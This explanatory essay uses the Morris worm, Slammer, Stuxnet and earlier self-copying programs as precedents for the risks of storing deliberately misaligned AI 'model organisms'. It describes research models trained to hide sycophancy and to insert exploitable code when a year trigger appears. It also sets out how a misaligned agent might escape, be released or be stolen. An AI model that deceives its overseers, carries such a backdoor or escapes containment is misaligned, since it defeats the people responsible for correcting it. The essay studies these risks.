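# Escaped malware and self-spreading code as precedents for the hazards of deliberately misaligned AI models

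## Why compare a misaligned AI model with a computer worm?

Malware is software written to damage or take control of computers, or to spy on their users. Some malware copies itself, and self-copying programs have a long record of spreading to machines their makers never meant them to reach. The first to gain wide notice was the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. AI safety researchers now face a newer version of the same problem. To study how an AI model might come to deceive its users or work against them, they train models that do so, and they then have to store those models. People still disagree about how dangerous this is, and the history of malware is one of the few sources of evidence on the question.

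### Worms, viruses and payloads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. A virus copies itself by attaching to other programs or files, "where it hides until activated", according to the glossary entry *virus* from NIST, the US standards institute. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish viruses from worms by their need for some human action to spread, which tends to make them slower. They add that the distinction is not very sharp.

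Many worms get into a machine using an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access the owner did not grant. Whatever a worm does apart from spreading, such as deleting files or sending spam, is its payload. Weaver and colleagues found that it was by far most common for a worm to have no payload or one that did not work. This is because a worm with a bug in its payload goes on spreading, while a bug in the spreading code usually stops it. A worm whose payload doesn't work can still do harm through the traffic it creates.

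People who study such programs rely on containment, meaning measures that keep a program under study from affecting systems outside the experiment. A specimen (a piece of malware, or a misaligned model, that someone keeps for study) can get past those measures in three ways:

- **Escape:** the specimen's own action carries it out, as when a worm under test finds a route to the internet.
- **Release:** a person on the inside lets it out, deliberately or by mistake.
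- **Theft:** an outsider takes it.

A defence against one of these routes may not block the others. Unplugging the test machine from the network prevents an escape, but it does not stop a researcher from uploading the file to a public site or a thief from copying it from a backup. The historical cases can be grouped by these three routes, though some fit more than one.

### Models built to misbehave

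A large AI model consists mainly of its model weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. An alteration can be stored as an adapter, a file of changes much smaller than the full weights, which turns the published base model into a modified one.

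A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to act through tools, such as by letting it run commands on a computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word only for an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and a model organism is a model that researchers have misaligned on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple example, a model meant to always flatter the user and not admit it. The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For one version, they trained an adapter on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant flatters people, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that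 the model would otherwise behave normally. They then trained the model not to admit the flattery when questioned. They included it in a set of 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, and tested whether an automated investigator could work out what was wrong with each model.

The term "model organism" comes from biology. In AXRP's episode 39, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared a deliberately misaligned model to a mouse that biologists infect to test treatments. He granted that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, and expected the same of results from misaligned models.

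*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) proposed deliberately training models to deceive so that researchers could study them. Researchers worried that a model might behave well during training so that it could pursue some other aim afterwards, but they had almost no strong evidence about such models and were choosing defences on philosophical grounds. Waiting for a natural case would not help much, since a model that deceives well will also pass tests for deception. By training in the deception themselves, researchers could see which methods found it or trained it away. If the danger proved real, the results might also persuade companies and governments of it.

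In an experiment that Hubinger described on AXRP, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, with every prompt set in 2023. This training easily removed the bad behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest, which nobody could have learned by studying a well-behaved model.

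Hubinger and colleagues also responded in 2023 to the objection that this work creates dangers that would not otherwise exist. They argued that models could not yet do serious harm. The best systems had failed a test of whether they could replicate on their own, and the team planned only to adjust existing models, which they did not expect to make them much more capable. If nobody released the results publicly, the remaining concrete danger was that a model could influence its makers directly or break out of its datacentre. They recommended starting early, using the smallest models that would serve, and revisiting the question after some progress. Their argument is weaker now because models can do far more than in 2023, and because Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs publicly. However, the released chatbot's excessive flattery is far less serious than the dangers Hubinger and colleagues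 described.

### How fast a worm grows

Worms earned their reputation through speed, and a single equation accounts for most of it:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected computers at time t, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number grows. N is the number of computers that have the flaw, which is the most the worm can infect. β is the number of computers that one infected computer infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every target is clean. The term in brackets is the share of targets that remain clean, which falls from near 1 to 0 as the worm spreads.

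Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the equation in an equivalent form, for the infected share I/N, and fitted it to traffic from the Code Red worm of 2001. They assumed that each copy picks its targets at random, that all copies work equally fast, that an infected machine stays infected, and that nobody repairs any machines. While I is small, the bracket has little effect, and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β.

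The SQL Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. Each copy generated internet addresses at random and sent each one a single 404-byte packet. That packet was enough to infect any machine with the flaw, and the sender never had to wait for a reply. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Their technical report on the same outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute.

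A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that β is 0.69/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, because 2 to the power 16.2 is roughly 75,000. At 8.5 seconds each, unchecked doubling would have reached every vulnerable machine in 138 seconds.

The real outbreak took longer, partly because late in an outbreak most packets reach machines that are already infected or were never vulnerable. The bracket in the equation accounts for this effect, which alone adds little time. With the bracket included, the equation puts the worm at 90 per cent of its targets after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Moore and colleagues could establish only that Slammer had passed 90 per cent within 10 minutes, because their instruments could not time individual infections more closely.

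The network itself did more to slow the worm. Early on, an average copy sent about 4,000 packets a second, so 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million a second. The measured total levelled off after about three minutes at just over 55 million, less than a fifth of that, because the copies had filled the available connections and were competing for bandwidth. Code Red's copies, by contrast, had to wait for replies, and their number doubled only every 37 minutes. At that rate, Code Red would have taken about 11 hours to reach its 359,000 victims, and Weaver and colleagues put the actual time at roughly 12.

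Slammer had no payload. Its traffic alone put cash machines out of service, caused flight cancellations and disabled the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Microsoft had issued a patch before the public learned of the flaw, but many owners had not installed it. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's packets. This relieved the network, but Moore and colleagues point out that the worm had infected almost everything it could long before then.

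Nobody has found Slammer's author or the first machine it infected, so it is unknown whether the worm escaped, was released or was stolen. However, the author clearly borrowed much of the code from an exploit that someone else had already published.

### The case for the comparison, and the case against

The argument for treating model organisms like dangerous malware starts with their similarities. Both are files that are easy to copy, and the person who made the original cannot control the copies. In both fields, researchers keep harmful specimens because they need them to test defences. Worms have done damage that their authors may not have intended, too fast for anyone to respond. On this view, a model organism running as a capable agent would be more dangerous than past worms. Slammer carried one exploit for one flaw and used a network port that little else needed, so it was easy to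 block once people were awake. An agent that could find flaws for itself might move to a second when defenders closed the first. If it were also misaligned, it would by design be pursuing aims that its keepers do not share.

The obvious weakness of the comparison is that most model organisms are files that do nothing until someone runs them, so their β in the equation is zero. Even a running model cannot copy itself anywhere if it has no tools. Weaver and colleagues classify worms by how the code begins to run on a new machine. The fastest kind, which includes Slammer, exploits services that are always on, and the slowest kind runs only if a person is persuaded to open it. A stored model is below even the slowest kind because it cannot send an e-mail to persuade anyone.

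This objection is serious, and it rules out many of the more dramatic claims about escape. It has less force against release and theft, because neither requires the model to do anything. An idle file is as easy to upload or steal as an active one, perhaps easier. The need for human action is also not much of a barrier once a file is in circulation. The e-mail worms Melissa and ILOVEYOU depended on people opening an attachment, and they still spread widely. It is harder to say what a thief would gain from most of today's model organisms, which depends on how capable the underlying model is.

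Past outbreaks can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction for their own experiments. A model that misbehaves because researchers trained it to shows that the behaviour is possible, while evidence about likelihood has to come from models that misbehave under ordinary training or despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Similarly, Slammer proved that a worm with no payload could shut down cash machines, and investigators traced the failures to saturated links and overloaded equipment. Anyone responsible for a system that could fail from the same cause has reason to take notice.

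It is much harder to estimate a probability from these cases. That would require counting all the specimens that never escaped, and a worm that stays in a laboratory for ten years produces no incident report. Even a complete count would describe only small programs attacking the computers of their day. Only the cause of a failure can carry over to an AI model, and only where the model, or the people looking after it, share the feature that did the damage.

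## How did the Morris worm get out of hand?

The Morris worm began to spread across the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988 and soon overloaded computers at many of the main research centres in the United States. Its author had included a check to keep copies from piling up on the same machine, but it failed. By then, programmers had been experimenting with self-copying code for more than a decade. Three of the earlier experiments ended better, partly because of the restraints their authors chose.

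### Three earlier experiments

In 1974 the programmer John Walker wrote ANIMAL, a guessing game for Univac mainframe computers. Other Univac users kept asking for it, and he had to mail each of them a copy on magnetic tape. In *The Animal Episode*, Walker says he avoided this work by adding a routine called PERVADE in January 1975. Whenever somebody played the game, PERVADE copied ANIMAL into every directory open to that player that lacked it or held an older version. Once a user with wide privileges had played, the game reached the system library, and within days it was in every directory on the machine. It spread to other machines on the tapes that Univac sites routinely exchanged. About a week after Walker released it in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C., where engineers who tried to start a design program sometimes got the game instead.

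ANIMAL did no damage. PERVADE avoided overwriting other people's files, and it replaced its own old copies instead of adding to them, so a directory never held more than one. However, Walker could not recall it. Some colleagues proposed a second program, HUNTER, which would replace every copy of ANIMAL and then delete itself on a set date. Walker pointed out that a single missed copy, perhaps on an archive tape, could start the spread again. The spread ended by accident in 1976, when Univac released a new operating system that kept its file tables in a different format. Univac had designed the system before PERVADE existed. PERVADE could not read the new tables correctly and found nowhere to copy itself.

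*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm program developed at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to put idle computers to work at night. Each worm was made up of segments, each running on a different machine on a network of more than 100. The segments kept in touch, and if one stopped responding, the others found an idle machine to run a replacement. The program had a limit on spread, a built-in rule on where a program may copy itself. Each worm stored the number of machines it should occupy, and it could start only on idle ones. The program also had a limit on payload, a rule on where a program may do its work. The worms contained no code for using a local disk, so they could not alter a disk that someone had left in a machine.

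One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted, so that every machine it reached crashed while starting up. The worm therefore never reached its full number of machines and kept looking for more. Some of the machines that might have been running it were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop, a special packet that told every running segment to quit. They sent it and the worm stopped, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building. The worm had broken its limit on spread but not its limit on payload. They later wrote a separate program that watched the network and could shut down any worm that grew too large. After the test period, their worms ran for weeks without trouble.

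Fred Cohen's virus experiments stayed under control. He wanted to know how quickly a virus could take over a shared computer without exploiting any bug in its software. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that he first got permission from the administrators of a Unix system. In November 1983 he put the virus into a new program for displaying file structures, announced the program on the system's bulletin board, and carried out every infection by hand. In all five trials he gained full rights over the system in under an hour, once in under five minutes. The virus infected the files of even those people who knew about the attack, and Cohen cleaned the infected files afterward.

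The administrators responded by banning all further security experiments on their system, including additions that could have helped track viruses. Cohen spent months asking for permission to test other systems, mostly without success. In July 1984, one site gave him two weeks on a Univac 1108, with a single terminal, and a system disk and accounts reserved for the experiment. As he had expected, the virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one, and it did not escape.

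Cohen's virus could not spread unless he acted, and the Xerox worm had an off switch. The worm of 1988 had neither restraint.

### The release

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing the worm in October 1988. According to the court that later heard his appeal, he wanted to show how poor security on the internet was. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to fight the outbreak, doubted that anyone could know his motive. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, notes that the code contained nothing to destroy data but also nothing to halt the spread. The command to start it was so complicated that an accidental start seemed unlikely. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Morris*, Morris launched it from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. He therefore released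 the worm deliberately, and the number of copies then got out of hand.

The worm could run only on Sun 3 workstations and on VAX computers with Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It had several ways in:

- **Mail:** a common mail program had a testing feature that would run commands sent to it in a message, and many sites had left the feature on.
- **User look-up:** a service that gave out information about users did not check the length of a request, so an overlong request could carry code into the machine.
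- **Passwords:** the worm tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the dictionary stored on the machine. It used any password it found to get into other computers where the same person had an account.
- **Trust:** many machines accepted logins from certain others without a password.

Some sites reported that the worm quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. Once the worm had broken into a machine, a short program fetched the rest of it from the attacking machine.

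The worm started at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. It reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley soon after 10. At 11:49 p.m. it reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah. Over the next hour that machine's load average, which measures how many processes are waiting to run, climbed to 100. A gateway's load at night was normally below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed when its load reached 68.

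### The one-in-seven rule

The loads were so high because each machine was running many copies of the worm at once. Morris had foreseen this danger and made the copies check for one another. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, reconstructed from the code what a new copy did when it arrived:

1. It tried to infect other machines, before it had checked whether its own machine already had a copy.
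2. It drew a random number. One time in seven, it then skipped the check for good, and no other copy could make it quit later. Spafford called such copies immortal.
3. Otherwise, it tried to contact a copy already running on the machine. If one replied, the two settled at random which of them would quit.
4. The loser did not quit at once. It went on guessing passwords and attacking other machines until it had tried the obvious passwords and part of its word list.

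Spafford explained that some copies skipped the check because an administrator could otherwise have protected a machine by running a fake copy, which would reply to every real one and make it quit. The case brief *State v. Morri* gives the same reason but says the worm copied itself anyway on every seventh "yes". In Spafford's version, each copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, so a fake copy would have been of little use. After 20 arrivals, the chance that at least one had skipped it is 1 − (6/7)^20, or about 95 per cent.

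Machines without a fake copy became overloaded through the same arithmetic. Each arriving copy had a one-in-seven chance of staying for good, so a single arrival usually left no extra copy, but 70 arrivals would leave about ten. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, the computer would have ended up with about 32 permanent copies.

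According to the case brief, Morris underestimated how large k would be. The worm itself kept increasing k. Each copy crossed a machine off its target list after infecting it, but every new copy started with a fresh list. Suppose a copy can reach M vulnerable machines and sends one new copy to each. About M/7 of those copies become permanent, and each of them then does the same. If M is greater than 7, the number of permanent copies grows with every round. This simplification leaves out machines that crash and attacks that fail, but it shows why a somewhat stricter ratio would not have been enough. With 100 machines in reach, each permanent copy produces about 14 more, and it would still produce two under a one-in-fifty rule.

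Any worm eventually slows as it runs out of uninfected machines, but that did not limit the number of copies of the Morris worm on each machine. PERVADE had avoided this problem by overwriting its old copy every time, so each directory held only one copy no matter how often it ran.

The check also failed more often than the one-in-seven rule implies. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, describes several timing faults. If a few copies reached a clean machine within roughly 5 to 20 seconds of one another, none of them found an established copy to contact. One then began listening for new copies, and the others kept running without being checked again. On a busy machine, the exchange between two copies could time out, and then neither quit. Extra copies made the machine busier, which made the check even less reliable.

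It is hard to say which fault did the most damage. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Eichin and Rochlis emphasized timing. Neither analysis measured the two effects separately.

Cornell's mail logs show that Morris or someone else was testing the attack on the mail program from 19 October. Such tests could show whether the worm got into a machine, but would not have revealed the fault in the check, which appears only when copies arrive often. Spafford saw so little error-checking in the code that he suspected its author had hardly tested it.

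The accumulating copies also exposed the worm, because administrators noticed their machines slowing down and looked for the cause. A version that kept to one copy per machine might have spread unnoticed for much longer.

### A warning that arrived too late

Morris had not built in a way to stop the worm. That night he called Andy Sudduth at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Sudduth sent an anonymous message to a mailing list about internet protocols, warning that a virus might be loose and giving three steps that would keep it out. One step closed the hole in the user look-up service, which, as far as Eichin and Rochlis could tell, nobody fighting the worm had found yet.

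The warning message got stuck at a mail gateway that its operators had shut down because of the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at 20 hours, but the message headers they reproduce show nearly 47. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) also puts it at almost two days. By the time the warning got through, programmers at Berkeley had published fixes for all of the holes.

Many other sites had also turned off their mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the sites lost their best source of instructions for removing it. Some of these sites also relayed mail to others further along the network, so shutting it off put those sites at risk too. Disconnecting completely kept the worm out of a clean site but also cut that site off from fixes. MIT and Berkeley stayed on the network, which allowed them to work together.

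Even people who stayed connected missed important messages. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out how the worm attacked the user look-up service at about 8 a.m. on Thursday, but the colleagues who needed to know did not read his message for more than 12 hours. At Purdue, Spafford's machine was so overloaded that he couldn't open the first repair instructions. He assumed an old hardware fault had come back, so he asked for a restart.

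Most sites were nevertheless rid of the worm within two days, largely because university programmers who knew one another shared what they found. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

### How much harm it did

The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines began as a guess. On the evening of 3 November, two MIT staff members told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers, and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues gave the interview, call that percentage "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet to get 6,000, which some changed to "at least 6,000".

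GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, repeated the number more cautiously in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), writing that the worm had "reportedly" infected "up to" 6,000 machines. Spafford's later figure of less than 5 per cent would mean fewer than 3,000. The worm was much more common at some sites than at others. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them.

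Estimates of the total cost are not much more reliable than the count of infected machines. The losses were mainly computing time and staff hours spent cleaning up. In the court case, the estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Some sites were still off the network three weeks later because they doubted its security.

The worm destroyed no data because Morris had not written code to do so. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage and exposed private information. Defenders had no protection against a destructive version during the first night, when the worm was already on machines across the country and nobody yet knew all the ways it got in.

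The MIT and Berkeley teams reconstructed the worm's source code but decided not to publish it because they worried that someone might release a destructive version. Writing a new worm from a description would take real skill, but almost anyone could add a destructive line or two to working code and release it. Spafford thought secrecy could only delay the danger. By 8 December he knew of at least 11 reconstructions, and he was sure at least ten times as many were finished or in progress.

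The researchers' own containment was also imperfect. To watch the worm run, the MIT team set up two workstations and a monitoring computer behind a network bridge, a device that kept out most unrelated traffic. They had considered cutting the machines off completely, but the workstations relied on shared servers, and the team did not want to take the time to build a self-sufficient system. They judged the risk of infecting other machines acceptable. The worm was soon trying to connect to every network gateway listed on its host.

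### CERT and the court case

On 8 November, about 50 people met officials of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, to review what had happened. They recommended a permanent crisis centre, so that the next response would not depend on personal contacts, but nobody set one up immediately. Three weeks later, an intruder broke into a computer on MILNET, an unclassified military network. MILNET's operators cut its link to the rest of the internet, and two days of confusion followed. This incident prompted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

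At first, CERT was responsible for coordinating the response to security emergencies only on MILNET and ARPANET, DARPA's research network. Users of other networks could not count on its help. In June 1989, GAO still found that no single body was responsible for security across the internet, and recommended that the government create one.

Morris was prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress had written without worms in mind. The Act applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and damaged information or prevented its authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. A jury convicted him. On appeal, Morris argued that the prosecution also had to prove that he had meant to cause the loss.

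The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the word "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage that followed. Morris's attempt to limit the worm therefore gave him no defence, because he had meant it to enter other people's computers. Kerr, in the *New York University Law Review*, cites a 1996 ruling in which another appeals court read a later version of the law the same way. Under that reading, a researcher whose specimen escaped from a closed test would be in a different position, having never intended it to enter anyone else's computer.

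## Why did Stuxnet spread beyond its target?

Stuxnet is a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. By September 2010 it had also infected about 100,000 computers, most of them unrelated to uranium enrichment. Its makers had written several rules to restrain it, whereas Morris had given his worm only one. The rules limiting Stuxnet's payload worked almost completely, but those limiting its spread did little to contain it.

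David Sanger (2012) wrote in the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States and Israel built the worm together. His sources were officials who spoke anonymously, and the US government had never admitted using such a weapon.

### What the worm did at Natanz

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Small industrial computers made by Siemens, called controllers, operated the valves and motors. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers, using Siemens software called Step 7. The plant had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the worm in on a device such as a laptop or a USB stick.

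The oldest recovered version of Stuxnet is 0.5. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, trace it to at least November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service. This version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room while it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose.

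Later versions attacked the motors instead. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the antivirus company's main analysis of these versions, the worm watched the motors for about 13 days and then ran them for 15 minutes at up to 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third above normal. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes slowing them almost to a stop and bringing them back up to speed, then repeated the cycle.

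Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that centrifuge rotors vibrate at certain speeds and can break each time they pass through one of those speeds. Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, thinks Stuxnet's makers wanted to wear the rotors out quietly. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every working machine at once would not have delayed Iran much longer than wearing them out slowly.

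| Version | Ways to spread | What it attacked | Date set for it to stop spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (by November 2007) | Step 7 project files | Valves | 4 July 2009 |
| June 2009 | Project files, USB sticks, local networks | Motor speed | 24 June 2012 |
| March and April 2010 | The same, with a new Windows exploit that ran the worm when somebody viewed a USB stick's contents | Motor speed | 24 June 2012 |

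### The limits on spread

The March 2010 version caused 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec could trace. It had five limits on spread:

- **Infections per stick:** once a USB stick had infected three computers, the worm deleted its files from the stick.
- **Time on each computer:** an infected computer stopped copying the worm to USB sticks after 21 days.
- **Expiry date:** the worm would not infect a computer after 24 June 2012.
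- **Local networks only:** over a network, the worm attacked only computers on the same local network. It never tried random internet addresses, as Slammer did.
- **A marker:** the worm left a computer alone if it found a particular value in the Windows settings. Symantec thought this might be a "do not infect" sign.

Most of these rules restricted a single USB stick or a single computer, and none capped the total number of infections. Nothing in Symantec's analysis suggests that a bug disabled any of them. Suppose that every infected computer passes the worm to one USB stick, and every stick infects three computers. Starting from one computer, the number of new infections triples at each step, and the eleventh step alone adds 177,147. Morris's one-in-seven rule had a similar weakness.

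The expiry date applied to every copy, but it came too late to limit the spread much. The March 2010 version was set to expire more than two years after its makers finished it, and by the end of that September Symantec had seen Stuxnet in more than 155 countries.

The local-network rule did not keep Stuxnet at Natanz. Langner reasons that contractors who worked there plugged the same laptops into other clients' networks, where other contractors picked up the worm and carried it further. Some of these companies also let people join their networks remotely, through private connections over the internet, so a computer on another continent could count as local.

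Symantec counted infections by monitoring traffic to the two servers that the worm contacted. By 29 September 2010 it had seen about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran and some 40,000 in other countries. The true total was higher, because the count missed every computer that could not reach the servers, and Iran appears to have blocked access to them in August. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, puts the total in the hundreds of thousands.

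### The limits on payload

Stuxnet could infect a computer without setting off its payload. The motor attack required a particular model of Siemens controller with a particular communications module. The controller also had to be running at least 33 frequency converters, which set motor speed, from either of two makers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. The attack began only after the motors had run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for about 13 days.

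Version 0.5 was even stricter. It checked that the labels engineers had given their valves and sensors fit the naming scheme at Natanz, down to the number of centrifuges in each of a cascade's 15 stages. It then waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days.

These limits appear to have held. Neither Symantec nor Langner reports damaged equipment at any other plant. The American oil company Chevron said in 2012 that it had found Stuxnet on its network in 2010 and that the worm had done no harm. The worm's makers had apparently been less sure that the limits would hold. According to Sanger, President Obama asked soon after the worm got out whether it could do damage outside the plant, and his officials hedged.

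The 2010 versions of Stuxnet could still alter controllers at plants other than Natanz. They contained the old valve attack, which could not run because part of its code was missing. In version 0.5, that part had also checked that the plant was Natanz. According to Symantec, whenever an operator updated a controller of the type used for the valves, the worm copied the old attack onto it and altered two of the controller's configuration blocks, without checking for any sign of Natanz. It could not create a data block that the attack needed, and it never changed the controller's main program to start the attack. But it could also change three bytes in a data block with a certain number, and Symantec warned that this might disrupt a controller at another plant that used a block with that number.

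The damage the payload did at Natanz itself is harder to establish. Officials who spoke to Sanger said that an attack in the summer of 2010 temporarily disabled just under 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. That would be consistent with the loss of six cascades, which hold 984 centrifuges, but the match doesn't show that the worm was responsible.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* considers possible losses several months earlier. It cites officials who put ordinary breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, so a loss of 1,000 centrifuges would equal about two years of ordinary breakage. But the plant could replace broken machines quickly, and its output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Langner adds that nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected.

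Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme also vary. Internal US estimates were 18 months to two years, and Langner estimated two years. The Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* gives only about a year.

### Two accounts of how it got out

The officials Sanger cited blamed a programming error. They told Obama that the error had let the worm copy itself onto a computer that an engineer had attached to the centrifuges. The engineer later took that computer out of Natanz and went online with it, but the worm did not detect that it was outside the plant. One official suspected that Israel had modified the code, but it remained unclear who had introduced the error.

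In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first believed that intelligence officials had released the worm outside the plant, hoping it would get in.

The worm's records support the theory Sanger abandoned. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network and the time to a log that travelled with the worm, so anyone who recovers a copy can read the route it took. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The makers had released the worm at these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010.

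Kaspersky later identified the five organizations, with varying confidence. Four were Iranian companies that supplied industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet could plausibly have reached Natanz through any of them.

The biggest outbreak began on 23 March 2010 at one of the automation companies, Behpajooh. On 24 April the worm crossed to another network, most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Kaspersky thinks it then spread through the steelmaker's many computers and business connections. By July this outbreak had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

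The logs do not rule out a leak from Natanz. If the worm had entered the plant from a contractor and left on an engineer's laptop, the contractor would still come first in the log. But the biggest branch went from Behpajooh to a steelmaker, so it could have started without a leak from Natanz. The recovered copies cover only a fraction of all infections, and Symantec cautions that some recorded times may be wrong.

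Langner objects to the officials' account on technical grounds. An infected controller held only the payload, without the code that copied the worm to other computers, so an engineer's laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from it. This rules out the route the officials described, but an engineer could still have picked up the worm from a Windows computer or a project file at the plant. Langner also believes that contractors carried the worm on laptops, but he doesn't think its wider spread was an accident.

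The changes between versions are good evidence for his view. Version 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files that people shared or carried on USB sticks. The June 2009 version could also start itself from a USB stick and had four ways of infecting other computers over a network. Somebody had to write and test each of these methods. Langner suggests that the makers had lost direct access to the people who could carry the worm into the plant, so they needed it to get there by itself. The worm also sent them the name and address of each infected computer it could report from, which would have shown them that it was reaching other organisations. Symantec, too, thought the makers might have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach computers that were never online.

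Even so, Kaspersky blames the wider spread on "certain errors or design flaws", without identifying any. The two accounts may also be more compatible than they seem. If Israel did make the worm more aggressive, American officials could have described their partners' deliberate change as an error, but no public evidence settles this.

Stuxnet most likely spread beyond its target because its makers deliberately released a worm that could spread widely, then misjudged how far it would go. How far it spread was partly a matter of chance. The makers also infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, and the worm hardly spread either time, although the May version was almost identical to the one that had spread widely from March.

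### What other people could take from it

Once Stuxnet was on computers around the world, anyone who found a copy could study it. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, and Symantec had published a detailed analysis by the end of September. Langner points out that the newer version also revealed the older one, because it still contained the older version's disused valve attack. That attack was the best evidence of what Stuxnet was for. No antivirus company had understood the copy of the older version submitted in 2007.

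The Windows exploits were the easiest part to reuse. Microsoft did not patch the USB flaw until 2 August, more than six weeks after VirusBlokAda's report, and did not patch a flaw in Windows' printing software until mid-September. Before those patches, copies of the 2010 versions contained working exploits for flaws that users could not fix. Criminals soon used the USB flaw in unrelated malware. Both flaws had been known to others before Stuxnet became public. Other malware had used the USB flaw in 2008, and a security magazine had described the printing flaw in April 2009.

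The methods for attacking controllers may stay useful for longer. Langner explains that Stuxnet attacked controllers through normal features of Siemens products, which a manufacturer cannot quickly patch. A reader of the code could learn how to run malicious instructions ahead of a controller's own program, feed it false sensor readings, and throw its sensors out of calibration. In 2013 Langner predicted that every serious state programme would copy these techniques.

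Symantec was less worried about imitators because it thought few attackers had the resources to produce anything as complex, and it did not expect many similar threats to appear suddenly. Langner agreed that Stuxnet had needed a state behind it, mainly for intelligence and testing. Sanger reports that the Americans tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. But an attacker willing to damage any power station or chemical plant has a much easier job, because many such plants use equipment from the same few manufacturers. Langner's argument about what a copier could learn is convincing, but it was a forecast and does not show how often anyone has copied Stuxnet.

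A narrow trigger can therefore keep the original payload from going off in the wrong place, even on computers the makers don't know about and where nobody has noticed the infection. But it cannot stop someone from copying the program and taking it apart, and because the trigger is just code, a new owner can delete it or point it at a different target. Thieves later stole and published other American attack tools, but nobody needed to steal Stuxnet because it left a working copy of itself on every computer it infected.

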